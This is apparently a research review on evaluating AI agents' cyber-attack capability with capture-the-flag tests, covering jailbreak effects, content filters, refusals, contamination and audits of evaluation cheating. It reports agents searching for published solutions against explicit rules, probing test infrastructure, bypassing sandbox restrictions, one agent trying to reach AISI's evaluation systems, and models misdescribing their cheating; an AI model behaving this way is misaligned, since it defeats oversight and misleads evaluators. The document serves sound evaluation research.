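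Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often a jailbreak got an answer and how good the answers were. This is the strongest evidence against ranking jailbreaks by compliance alone, although it comes from mathematics and multiple-choice biology questions. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether jailbreaks make models less capable. According to Nikolić and colleagues, the StrongREJECT benchmark showed a loss, while AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, showed little loss. Both benchmarks relied at least partly on judges, and AgentHarm's result covered only one jailbreak.

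Jailbreaks may reduce a model's capabilities less as models improve. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models with five sets of multiple-choice biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. The strongest jailbreak against Anthropic's deployed filters reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks to make a model less useful to attackers.

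Nikolić and colleagues found no such benefit from capability when they compared three sizes of Llama 3.1. The choice of jailbreaks may explain part of the difference, because 19 of the 28 in the later study disguise the request in a code, which stronger models are better at reading. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. No single way was best more than about 20% of the time, so a tester who tries only one may underestimate what a jailbroken model can do.

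Multiple-choice questions also make losses in accuracy look smaller than they are, because a model can get about 25% on four-option questions by guessing. On one of the biology sets, Haiku 4.5 fell from 82.2% to 55.1%, a relative loss of 33%. If it guessed whenever it didn't know, its accuracy above chance fell from 57.2 to 30.1 percentage points, a relative loss of 47%. Guessing doesn't inflate flag scores in this way, because a model has almost no chance of guessing a long random flag.

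An exploit usually takes many steps, so testing a jailbroken model on agent tasks is a closer comparison than testing it on single questions. Zhu and colleagues ran a preliminary agent test of nine jailbreaks, with 30 biology tasks for each. They used a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training, which isolated the jailbreaks' effect on the quality of its work. Performance fell by an average of 40%, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on single questions. The true loss could be larger, because the agents often dropped the disguise partway through and a real monitor might have noticed, or smaller, because a skilled attacker might have adapted the jailbreaks better.

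No one appears to have published the equivalent experiment for cyber attacks, with flags and all three conditions. In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues asked developers to give researchers access to unaligned models, which would be a step toward it, and named cybersecurity as a field with reliably checkable tasks. The biology results are a poor guide to the size of the loss in exploit development, but they suggest that the loss depends heavily on the model, the jailbreak and the length of the task.

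### Filters and refusals in ExploitGym

ExploitGym reports results for one model under two of the three conditions. Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments through access programmes in which OpenAI and Anthropic switch off content filters for approved security researchers. With the filters off, GPT-5.5 exploited the intended flaw in 120 of the 898 tasks. When they switched OpenAI's default filters back on and gave the model the standard prompt, the filters blocked every attempt.

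In 88.2% of the blocked runs, the filters stopped the agent before it made any tool calls. In the rest, the agent made an average of 4.4 requests to the model and was still examining the target when the filters stopped it. None of these runs made any progress towards an exploit. A judge that looked only at the first reply might have counted the second group as compliant, since the agent had started work.

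This is good evidence that the filters stop undisguised requests for exploit development. It is no evidence about jailbreaks, because Wang and colleagues did not try to get past the filters. It also doesn't show how often the filters block legitimate work, since a filter that blocked every message about security would do just as well on this test.

The runs without filters also show that "safeguards off" can be an approximation, because the access programmes remove the filters but leave the refusal training in place. GPT-5.4 refused to continue for safety reasons 36 times, and GLM-5.1 refused 23 times. Such refusals lower the number of solves with safeguards off, which makes a jailbreak look more effective than it is.

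Refusals probably lower GPT-5.4's baseline only slightly. It solved 54 tasks and refused 36 times, which is about 4% of all tasks if each refusal was on a different task. At its success rate on the remaining tasks, it would have solved about two of the refused ones. In the extreme case where it could have solved all 36, the baseline would rise from 54 to 90, and a jailbroken model with 27 solves would have a retained capability of 30% instead of 50%. The tester can narrow this range by rerunning the refused tasks on a version without refusal training.

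### Refusal or inability

A common objection to flag scores is that a missing flag doesn't show whether the model refused or couldn't do the task. The difference matters for safety because a better jailbreak might overcome a refusal but couldn't give the model an ability it lacks.

A low flag score can be misleading. In HackWorld, Ren and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet operate a computer through the screen, and it captured none of the 36 flags. The same model captured 38 of 50 flags in tests by Shao and colleagues, which used a different agent system. The two sets of challenges differed, but 26 of HackWorld's 36 came from NYU CTF Bench, the source of the other 50. Ren and colleagues attribute the low scores in their study mainly to weak planning and poor use of tools. A reader who saw only the zero could not rule out refusal or conclude that the model was unable to attack websites.

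The three-condition design addresses much of this objection because the runs without safeguards show which challenges the model can solve. If the model solves a challenge in eight of ten runs without safeguards and in none with them, lack of ability is unlikely to explain the failures. The tester can leave out challenges that the model never solves without safeguards, since they provide no information about the jailbreak.

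The tester should also record refusals and filter blocks separately from other failures, which can have many causes, such as too short a time limit. The system records filter blocks, and a judge is well suited to recognising refusals in the model's own words. But the judge needs to read the whole trajectory. Saha and colleagues found that putting a model inside an agent raised the attack success rate by a factor of 1.6, because the model often refused at first and then went ahead during later planning and tool use.

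A model might still make a weak attempt without openly refusing, or report that the target is unexploitable after little investigation. If this happens only with safeguards on, comparison with the baseline will show a loss of capability but not its cause.

### Requests framed as a game

People solve capture-the-flag puzzles for fun and in class, so a model may help with a puzzle when it would refuse to take the same steps against a company's server. The test would then make the safeguards look weaker than they are against a direct request to attack a real system. The near absence of refusals in the 2024 benchmarks fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since those models may have been just as willing to help with other security requests.

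Attackers already use the capture-the-flag framing as a pretext. One of the 28 jailbreaks in the study by Zhu and colleagues presents a forbidden question as a capture-the-flag challenge. It came from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report ways around the company's safeguards. If the framing weakens the safeguards, a tester who describes every task as a competition has added part of a jailbreak to the no-jailbreak condition.

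The ExploitGym result shows that including a flag isn't enough to get a request past every filter. Other filters may depend more on the wording. In describing the safeguards for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists penetration testing and exploit development among the activities it expects to block, and education and certification among the harmless ones. A practice challenge could fall into either group.

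Testers can measure the effect of the framing by changing only the description of the task. The same target and secret can be presented as a competition puzzle, an authorised security test or an attack on a fictional company. The secret could be a customer record containing a random number, so it doesn't have to look like a flag. If the model solves 30 challenges presented as puzzles but only three presented as attacks, with safeguards on both times, the difference is the effect of the framing. Running every version with safeguards off as well would show whether the new description had made the task harder, as the unicorn problems did for mathematics.

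### What a flag leaves out about the request

Even when the framing is controlled, a flag shows whether an attack works, not whether the request was harmful. The checker has no information about who sent the request or what authorisation they had, so a student, a security consultant and a thief could send the same request, receive the same exploit and capture the same flag. Anthropic similarly distinguishes legitimate from harmful exploit development by who is doing it and with what authorisation.

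A model that agrees to write ransomware has broken its developer's rules even if the program crashes and the flag check records a 0. To measure how often a model agrees to harmful requests, the developer needs judge verdicts, so the relevant number in the invented case is the 85%.

A working exploit also doesn't show that the attacker gained anything new. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that considers how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak scores lower for going beyond existing tools if many of its outputs don't work and an expert has to pick out the good ones. Flags can measure how many outputs work, but the score also depends on what other tools are available. One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbroken model that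 finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. In December 2021, when the example assumes no other tool could find the flaw, this would have been a serious jailbreak. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output gets the lowest rating.

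## Flags obtained without an exploit

Since late 2025, several research groups have searched the trajectories of cyber tests for flags that agents obtained without attacking the target. Their results range from 0.3% to 37.1%, largely because the groups count different things.

### Routes to the flag

| Route | How the agent gets the flag | How a tester can close the route |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed flag | It reads the flag in a place that requires no attack, such as a file supplied with the task | Put the flag behind a security boundary and check what an ordinary user can read |
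| Looked-up solution | It finds the flag or a published solution on the internet | Restrict network access or use unpublished challenges |
| Recall | The model reproduces a flag from its training data | Use a dynamic flag |
| Guess | It builds a likely flag from hints in the task | Use a long random flag and limit submissions |
| Probing of the test's infrastructure | It searches the testing software, or the machine it runs on, for the answer | Keep the answer and the checker out of the agent's reach |

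These routes can overlap. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, discovered that agents had taken a Cybench flag from a configuration file accidentally left in the environment. The flag was within reach, but an agent had to look through the test's own settings to find it.

In CAISI's logs, every model tried to guess a Cybench flag on at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts. The guesses usually combined words from the task description, and none succeeded.

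An agent that looks up a static flag and copies it from a web page hasn't exploited anything. If it finds only the method, it still has to carry out the attack, so the exploit is real even though the agent didn't discover it. Auditors disagree about how to count such runs.

A shortcut can also replace part of an attack. AISI's Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network of several machines that takes many linked steps to attack. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models reached the final goal in every completed run, but a configuration mistake let them contact protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI disclosed the mistake with the result. The models still had to attack hardened services, so the runs are evidence of skill, but they don't show that the models can carry out the whole attack AISI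 designed.

### How CTF-ABACUS traces a flag

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* presents CTF-ABACUS, a framework for determining from an agent's trajectory where the flag came from. The researchers tested six models on 240 challenges from Cybench, InterCode-CTF, CTFTiny and a set from the training platform Hack The Box. Three models came from American developers (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen 3.7 Max). The models made 1,435 attempts, each with a $3 limit on model costs.

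In the agent system for these tests, a planner delegates work to other agents. CTF-ABACUS first merges the agents' records into one sequence of steps, *e*₁ to *e*ₙ. Each step *e*ᵢ = (*a*ᵢ, *o*ᵢ) pairs an action with the response to it. A judge model then labels every step with a technique and a phase of the attack. The phases, which come from a penetration testing standard, are preparation, intelligence gathering, vulnerability analysis, exploitation and post-exploitation.

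The framework then looks for the flag's first appearance, *f*, the first submission, *s*, and the first real exploit, ξ. Ordinary software can find the flag and the submission because both are in the record word for word. The framework also records whether the flag first appeared in a response from the environment, in material from an outside source or in the agent's own reasoning. Finding the exploit takes judgement, and the researchers had no reference solutions to compare with, so a judge model decides which step, if any, first exploited the target.

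A run is labeled a genuine solve if the target revealed the flag after an exploit, and an "undemonstrated exploit" if the target revealed it with no exploit beforehand. A flag from an outside source counts as looked up. If the flag appears only in the agent's reasoning, a human reviewer decides whether the agent derived it, recalled it, guessed it or picked it up from the context of the run.

An agent can legitimately solve a reverse-engineering or cryptography puzzle by deriving the flag. For example, it might read a short program that scrambles a flag and work backwards to the original without running anything.

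### Where 1,056 flags came from

After excluding 47 unusable runs, the researchers found a valid flag in 1,056 trajectories. In about 770 of these (72.9%), the agent executed an attack before obtaining the flag. In another 115 (10.9%), the agent derived the flag by reasoning that the human reviewers accepted. The other 171 (16.2%) had neither an executed attack nor accepted reasoning.

Models obtained 151 of the 171 unsupported flags because the flags were left exposed, and 17 through recall or look-up. The reviewers attributed nine of those 17 to recall, which leaves eight look-ups. On these benchmarks, contamination (a model having already seen the challenges or their answers) was a much smaller problem than exposed flags.

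The exposure figure of 151 runs may be too high, because it includes every run in which the target revealed the flag and the judge saw no exploit, even if the judge missed one. The researchers acknowledge that on trivial challenges an exploit can look like a shortcut, even to a human reviewer. In some beginners' puzzles, finding and reading the right file may be the intended solution.

Whether an agent came across an exposed flag also varied by model. At least one model recovered the flag in 196 of the challenges, but only five challenges exposed it to all six models. In 40.3% of the 196, some models recovered the flag through an attack and others recovered it without one. The share is still 33.2% if derived flags count as supported. A tester who finds a proper exploit in one model's trajectory therefore can't assume that another model also used an exploit to get the flag on the same challenge.

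In both of the paper's case studies, the agent could not reach the program or target it needed. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to download the program for an InterCode-CTF task, remarked that the challenge was well known and produced the flag from memory. Claude Opus 4.8 could not connect to the target of a Cybench task, so it took the flag from a solution published in the competition organisers' public repository. Neither task could be solved as intended in that environment, but an ordinary flag check would have recorded both as successes. Running a known solution against the target before each test would catch these environment faults.

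The share of recovered flags that were unsupported ranged from 8.6% on CTFTiny to 31.0% on Cybench. Much of this difference reflects how often the agents recovered a flag. The typical model did so in 86% of its CTFTiny runs and 36% of its Cybench runs, so unsupported flags appeared in roughly 7% and 11% of all runs, respectively. These rates are fairly close, but false captures distort the Cybench results far more because there are fewer genuine captures.

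### The effect on scores and rankings

When the researchers counted only flags that followed an executed attack, each model's score fell by 17.4–22.6%. These figures appear to be percentage points, because the 286 flags recovered without an executed attack make up 20.6% of the 1,388 usable runs, which is within that range, but 27.1% of the recovered flags, which is above it.

This drop includes the 115 derived flags, which count as failures under the stricter score. That is reasonable in a test of break-ins, but not in one that also covers cryptography and reverse engineering. In one reverse-engineering task, all six models derived the flag by valid reasoning and lost credit for it. If derived flags count, the average drop is about 12 points instead of 21.

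The stricter score also changed the order of the models. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It ranged from −0.06 on the Hack The Box tasks to 0.88 on Cybench. With only six models, a few changes of position are enough to produce such figures. Every model's score fell by a similar amount, so the order probably changed mainly because the scores were already close. The choice of model explained only 0.2% of the variation in the correction between runs, less than the researchers would expect by chance, while the choice of benchmark explained 3.7%. The results are therefore better evidence about the benchmarks than about which models take shortcuts.

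### Checking the labels

Reconstructing whole trajectories is laborious, so the researchers tried a simple detector. It found the command that first produced the flag and used keywords to classify that command as suspicious or not. It marked 28.2% of the genuine solves and 29.0% of the unsupported ones as suspicious, so it barely distinguished the two. Its F1 score, which combines the share of solves marked suspicious that were unsupported with the share of unsupported solves it caught, was 0.28 out of 1. Marking every recovered flag as suspicious would have scored about 0.43, if derived flags count as unsupported.

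The detector failed because the same command can mean different things. Reading the text inside a program file may be careful analysis, or it may just reveal a flag that the designer left there. Summary statistics for whole runs did little better. Given a random pair of runs, one genuine and one unsupported, the best statistic ranked them correctly about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

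Two judge models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each labelled every run separately, partly so that neither could favour solvers from its own family. The percentages above come from the Claude judge. To check the labels, security researchers reviewed 92 runs without seeing the framework's verdicts. Their verdicts matched the framework's on 93.5% of the genuine solves and 86.7% of the undemonstrated exploits.

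These rates fit 72 of 77 genuine solves and 13 of 15 undemonstrated exploits, so the check on the exposure label seems to rest on only 15 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 96%. Errors at these rates would still have little effect on the main result. If the human reviewers were right in every disagreement, the share of flags that followed an executed attack would fall from 72.9% to about 70%.

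### Dreadnode's test of anti-cheating prompts

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instructions can stop agents from taking shortcuts. It ran 22 models from seven developers on 23 Cybench tasks of medium difficulty, once under each of three prompts. All the agents could search and read the web, and each run could last up to 30 minutes or 1,000 steps.

The baseline prompt contained no rule about cheating. The standard prompt included instructions for the agent to exploit the actual vulnerability, not to search the internet for the solution and not to look for the flag in the test's infrastructure. The severe prompt added a statement that the evaluation was monitored, a list of prohibited actions and a threat of automatic failure.

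A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked each trajectory for signs of cheating. It tended to miss them in trajectories of more than 100 messages, so the researchers added a program that searched for telltale patterns, such as a competition's name in a web search. The judge then re-evaluated the cases where their results differed, and a person settled any remaining differences.

Kouremetis and colleagues report two scores. With *S* clean passes and *C* passes that involved cheating on *N* tasks, they are:

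Pass rate = (*S* + *C*) / *N*

Solve rate = *S* / *N*

| | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 210 | 204 | 185 |
| Clean passes | 132 | 174 | 174 |
| Passes with cheating | 78 | 30 | 11 |
| Pass rate | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Solve rate | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Runs with a cheating attempt | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |

The standard column covers 21 models because the researchers left out Grok 4.20, which ended most of its runs under that prompt almost immediately.

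The prompts reduced cheating, but eight models still had at least one cheated pass under the severe prompt. Runs with a prohibited web search fell from 161 at baseline to 25 under the severe prompt, while runs with probing of the infrastructure rose slightly, from 15 to 20. In seven runs under the severe prompt, the agent mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. In one of these, Qwen 3.6 Plus noted that it should not read a published solution, kept working for about 80 messages without success, and then opened it.

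The researchers work for Dreadnode, a security company that sells the platform they used for the runs. The company may benefit if customers conclude that raw benchmark scores need auditing. But the paper gives results for every model and task, so readers can check its conclusions against the data.

### What the baseline shows about capability

Kouremetis and colleagues interpret the gap between pass rate and solve rate as inflation. At baseline, GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks but only two cleanly, so they describe its score as inflated fivefold. Their results under the other prompts suggest much less inflation.

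The baseline agents had a web search tool and no instruction against using it to find solutions. Many real attackers would search too. It makes sense to call this cheating when judging the score, because a copied answer doesn't measure skill at attacking. But the searching is weak evidence that the models were willing to break rules, because they hadn't received any. Their behavior under the standard and severe prompts is better evidence of that.

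The definition of a cheated pass is also broad. It includes runs in which the agent searches for the challenge's published solution, even if the search returns nothing and the agent then finds the exploit on its own. It also includes runs in which the agent looks up the method but performs the attack itself. In one baseline run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent more than 200 messages trying to get past an access restriction, looked up the missing idea and then carried out the attack. CTF-ABACUS would probably label such a run a genuine solve, since an exploit came before the flag. This difference helps explain why look-ups are so much rarer in one study than in the other.

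The strongest evidence against equating solve rate with capability comes from comparing results under two prompts with different rules. The 21 models with valid runs under both prompts passed 205 tasks at baseline, 130 of them cleanly. Under the standard prompt they passed 204, 174 of them cleanly. Cheated passes fell by 45 and clean passes rose by 44, so the total barely changed. Many of the agents that looked up a solution could evidently have solved the task without it.

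Suppose that a share *q* of the cheated passes would have been clean if the agent hadn't taken a shortcut. Capability is then (*S* + *qC*) / *N*, which equals the solve rate when *q* is 0 and the pass rate when *q* is 1. Setting 130 + 75*q* equal to the 174 clean passes under the standard prompt gives a *q* of about 59%. This estimate is rough because some of the extra clean passes may have come from runs in which the agent had cheated and still failed, and because the instruction to exploit the actual vulnerability may have made agents try harder.

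Chance is unlikely to explain the total. Each model attempted each task only once per prompt, and among pairs of runs without cheating, the outcome changed 18.9% of the time. Random changes at that rate would typically shift the total by about ten passes in either direction, far fewer than 44. For a single model, however, Kouremetis and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from a difference of four tasks or fewer. In a shorter version for the company's website, Kouremetis (2026) writes that the prompts backfired and increased cheating in four models, but the full paper treats such small increases as normal variation.

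The difference is much larger for some models. GPT-5.4 had ten baseline passes, two of them clean, but solved nine tasks cleanly when the standard prompt told it not to cheat. Claude Opus 4.8 had 19 baseline passes, eight of them clean, and solved 20 tasks cleanly under the same prompt. A safety team that counted only that model's clean baseline passes would have underestimated its capability by more than half.

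On other tasks, cheating did inflate the results. Seven models passed the cryptography task failproof at baseline, all by cheating, and no model solved it cleanly under any of the three prompts. By contrast, six models passed the web task frog-waf at baseline, also all by cheating, but six passed it under the severe prompt, five of them cleanly. Evaluators therefore have to check each task separately to learn whether a model that cheated could also have solved it cleanly.

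Another cryptography task, robust-cbc, shows how much results can depend on the set-up. In the CTF-ABACUS study, all six models recovered the flag because the environment exposed it directly. In the Dreadnode study, only three of 22 models passed the task at baseline, all by cheating, and none solved it cleanly under any prompt. Comparing the two pass rates without reading the trajectories would give a badly mistaken idea of the task's difficulty.

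### AISI's audit

AISI counted attempts to cheat in its own cyber tests, defining cheating as an out-of-scope or explicitly forbidden action that takes a shortcut to the goal. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for the five models, each of which AISI tested in 475 runs:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
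| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These are attempts, so they don't show how many flags the models obtained by cheating. AISI staff manually review the trajectories behind every capability result it publishes, and as far as AISI knows, no successful cheating has gone undetected in those results. The reviewers could still have missed a well-hidden shortcut, and AISI warns that reviewing may get harder as models improve.

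With 475 runs each, neighbouring models in the table differ by little more than chance would produce, but chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between the highest and lowest rates. Neither AISI nor Kouremetis and colleagues found a clear relation between capability and cheating, and AISI thinks the details of training matter more. According to The Decoder, the OpenAI models cheated mostly by attacking systems outside the task or searching the internet, while the Claude models more often bypassed their sandbox restrictions.

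Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for reading the trajectory. When AISI asked, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but said it was allowed, possibly because they misunderstood the rules. The models' visible reasoning was often no more useful. Claude Opus 4.7 produced none for 87% of its cheating actions, because the model controls when it writes out its reasoning.

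As in the CTF-ABACUS case studies, the most extreme attempt happened on a broken task. AISI had accidentally made one challenge impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes another cyber test, in July 2026, in which agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. OpenAI and Anthropic have also reported incidents of their own.

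More recent models still cheat, at least on a broader measure. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that cheating rates on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, range from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. CheatBench covers shortcuts in general, so these rates aren't comparable with those from flag tests.

### Why the audits disagree

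The lowest figure comes from *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman's summary of CAISI's search through its old test logs. They report that at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs contain a successful solution obtained by cheating. The 3.4% figure comes from the Meerkat study by Stein, Brown and colleagues. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, that study found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, by four models that searched for published solutions or overwrote tests.

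| Audit | What it counts | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman | Passes due to cheating | All Cybench runs | 0.3% |
| Meerkat | Passes due to cheating | Cybench passes | 3.4% |
| AISI | Attempts to cheat | All runs of AISI's cyber tasks | 7.8–14.1% |
| *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* | Flags without an attack or a valid derivation | Recovered flags on four benchmarks | 16.2% |
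| Kouremetis and colleagues, baseline | Attempts to cheat | All runs of 23 Cybench tasks | 33.0% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, baseline | Passes with an attempt to cheat | Passes on 23 Cybench tasks | 37.1% |

The reported rates differ partly because they use different denominators. The 78 cheated passes in the Dreadnode baseline are 37.1% of all passes but 15.4% of all 506 runs. The share of passes is comparable to Meerkat's 3.4%, and the share of runs to CAISI's 0.3%. On these matched measures, the Dreadnode rates are still about 11 times Meerkat's and 50 times CAISI's.

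Some of the remaining difference comes from how each group defined cheating. CAISI counted only runs that a person had confirmed as successful cheating. It found four on Cybench, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, which implies that it searched roughly 1,100 to 1,600 runs. It also observed that attempts were much more common than successes. Kouremetis and colleagues counted a pass as cheated if the agent had made a suspicious search at any point, whether or not the search helped.

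The missing rule against look-ups can't explain the gap between CAISI and Dreadnode, because CAISI's prompt didn't forbid them either, as *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges. The tools are a more likely cause. CAISI's agents had to reach the internet through a command line or a Python program, whereas Dreadnode's had dedicated tools for searching and reading web pages. CAISI's logs also included much older models, such as GPT-4o, and only o3 and GPT-5 solved Cybench tasks by looking up answers. No published test has varied the tools, models and definitions separately, so how much each contributes is unknown.

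AISI's rates, 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, are closer to Dreadnode's results with rules in the prompt, which were 8.5% under the severe prompt and 18.6% under the standard one. This agreement may be partly accidental because the tasks and models differ, but comparing AISI's rates with the 33.0% from a test without rules would be misleading.

### Rules, network access and scoring

Blocking all internet access would stop look-ups but could also make agents seem weaker than they are. CAISI found that its agents mostly used the internet to install software. Some also consulted documentation or, for cryptography tasks, a public database of factored numbers. A human attacker would do the same, so CAISI now lets agents in its cyber tests install software and visit a list of approved sites, and blocks all other internet access.

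Instructions take less work but need careful wording. CAISI advises testers to state all the rules they intend to enforce and no others. One of its old prompts told models not to look up any further details about a vulnerability, although the testers thought it reasonable to download the target's source code. A model that followed the rule would have been at a disadvantage against one that ignored it.

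Judges that look for cheating also work better with more information. CAISI's reviewer models raised many false alarms on capture-the-flag tasks because designers hide flags in many ways. The models became much more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution. Combining the verdicts of several models also reduced the effect of occasional errors.

When a reviewer finds a shortcut, the tester has to decide how to score the run. The Dreadnode baseline's pass rate is 41.5% if cheated passes count as successes and 26.1% if they count as failures. Leaving out every run with a cheating attempt gives 132 clean passes in 339 runs, or 38.9%, but this favours the easier tasks, because agents cheated most on tasks they rarely solved cleanly. None of these scores shows what the agent would have done without the shortcut, so the best option is to close it and rerun the task.

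## Public solutions and memorised challenges

Some shortcuts lie outside the challenge environment, where the tester cannot remove them. After a competition, players often publish write-ups, which explain how they solved each challenge and may include the flag. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, collected 8,361 write-ups from CTFtime, a website that tracks competitions. Organisers publish solutions too. Of the 150 competition challenges in *AICrypto* (2025), a benchmark of cryptography skills, 85 have an official solution online.

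The three standard benchmarks, InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench, all reuse old public challenges. A benchmark can also leak its own answers. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) describes an agent that installed NYU CTF Bench's public software package, which gives access to every flag in the benchmark, and read the flag it needed.

### Remembered flags, remembered methods and look-ups

A model may have memorised a challenge's flag during training, memorised the method of solving it, or found either one online during the run, and no simple defence stops all three. Memorisation is contamination because the exposure happened before the test, while looking up an answer depends on the tools and network access that the tester provides.

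| Defence | Remembered flag | Remembered method | Look-up during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic flag | Stops it | No effect | Stops copied flags, but not copied methods |
| No internet access | No effect | No effect | Stops it |
| New challenge | Stops it | Stops it, unless the challenge reuses a known trick | Stops it until someone publishes a solution |

Remembered methods are the hardest to detect. An agent that remembers how to solve a challenge still attacks the target and gets the flag from it, so its trajectory can look as if it had worked out the solution itself. Low counts of memorised flags, such as the nine recalled among 1,056 in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, therefore don't show that contamination is rare.

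Zhuo and colleagues tested how much knowing the solution method helps a model that doesn't have the flag. They ran six models on 658 old competition challenges, with and without write-ups that had the flags removed. With the write-ups, the average number of challenges solved rose from 168 to 217. Only 150 of the challenges had a matching write-up, so if results on the other 508 stayed the same, the extra solves amount to about a third of the challenges with write-ups. Dynamic flags would not have prevented any of these extra solves. The effect of contamination may be smaller, because a write-up in the prompt is probably more useful than a memory of it from training.

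### Old and live challenges in CTFusion

Lee and colleagues at KAIST in South Korea compared an old benchmark with challenges that had no public solutions yet. They entered agents in five online competitions in July and August 2025, after the stated training cutoffs of the three models they used: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model ran in two agent systems, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, with up to three attempts at each challenge and a limit of about $3 per attempt. They also ran the same six combinations on 180 challenges from the old benchmark, NYU CTF Bench.

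On average, the agents solved 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the live ones, and all six combinations did better on the old ones. Each combination solved between nine and 17 of about 176 live challenges, so small differences between combinations mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain the overall gap between old and live challenges.

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues gave D-CIPHER a web search tool and instructed it to start every challenge with a search. Its average solve rate on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, or from 68 to 130 solves across the three models. The researchers found 71 attempts to cheat in the logs. The agent copied the flag from an outside source in 63 of them and used a write-up in the other eight.

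These look-ups could account for the whole increase. If each of the 71 attempts produced a separate solve, excluding them would leave only 59 solves, fewer than without web search. The effect is uncertain because some of the attempts may have failed or involved the same challenge. Dynamic flags would have made the 63 copied flags useless, although some of those agents might have copied the method instead.

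Because the prompt required a search, the result shows how easily agents can find public solutions, but not how often they would look for them unprompted. In the study by Kouremetis and colleagues, agents could choose whether to search while working on Cybench, and every baseline pass on five of the 23 tasks involved cheating.

### Difficulty as an alternative explanation

The live challenges may have been harder. To check this, Lee and colleagues compared the weights that CTFtime assigns to competitions based on participation, results and community votes. The live competitions averaged 39.64, and the events in the benchmark averaged 31.64. Lee and colleagues consider these broadly comparable, but the difference suggests that greater difficulty explains at least part of the gap.

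The weights are also a poor guide to how hard a challenge is for an agent. In the New York University competition, finals challenges have a slightly lower average weight than qualifying challenges (31.4 against 35.5) for 2017 to 2021, the years in which both rounds have weights. Yet across the benchmark, agents succeeded in 6.5% of attempts on qualifying challenges and 3.4% on finals challenges. Success can therefore fall by almost half with no increase in weight, and the fall from old to live challenges was only somewhat larger. Contamination could also contribute to the difference between rounds if finals challenges have fewer public solutions.

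SekaiCTF's difficulty doesn't explain the gap. Five of the six combinations earned no rank there, apparently because they solved nothing, but leaving out its 37 challenges would raise the live average only to about 8%.

Lee and colleagues tried to isolate contamination by telling D-CIPHER not to use pre-trained knowledge or direct information about the challenge. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash together solved 35 of 360 challenges under this instruction, compared with 49 without it. The researchers conclude that a significant portion of the original success likely came from contamination. This is weak evidence, because chance would produce a difference this large about one time in ten if the runs were independent. The instruction may also have reduced the models' use of ordinary security knowledge, and a model may be unable to distinguish memorised solutions from those it works out.

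In *AICrypto*, by contrast, models did no better on the 85 challenges with official solutions online than on the 65 without, and tended to do worse. But organisers may be more likely to publish solutions to difficult challenges, and players may have published write-ups of some of the 65.

Lee and colleagues describe their contamination analysis as suggestive, not conclusive. The search experiment is good evidence that public solutions can inflate a score when agents have internet access. It remains unknown how much of the gap between 14.4% and 6.3% comes from memory.

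### Altered versions of old challenges

A tester can also change an old challenge and see whether models still solve it. Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, did this with 16 Python challenges, 14 from InterCode-CTF and two from Cybench. Their software, Evolve-CTF, produced 23 variants of each by renaming parts of the program, inserting useless code and misleading comments, or scrambling the program with an obfuscation tool. The reference solutions still had to work on every variant. The researchers tested 13 configurations of nine models, with five runs on each version.

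| Version of the challenge | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| Renamed | 97.3% |
| Several kinds of insertion combined | 64.0% |
| Renamed, with the combined insertions | 55.7% |
| Obfuscated, alone or with other changes | 22.9–28.8% |

The models clearly didn't depend on familiar names. The altered programs also take more work to analyse, so the larger drops are not a measure of memorisation. With the combined insertions, the models made almost twice as many tool calls as on the originals. In 97.9% of all failures, the model reached its limit of 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

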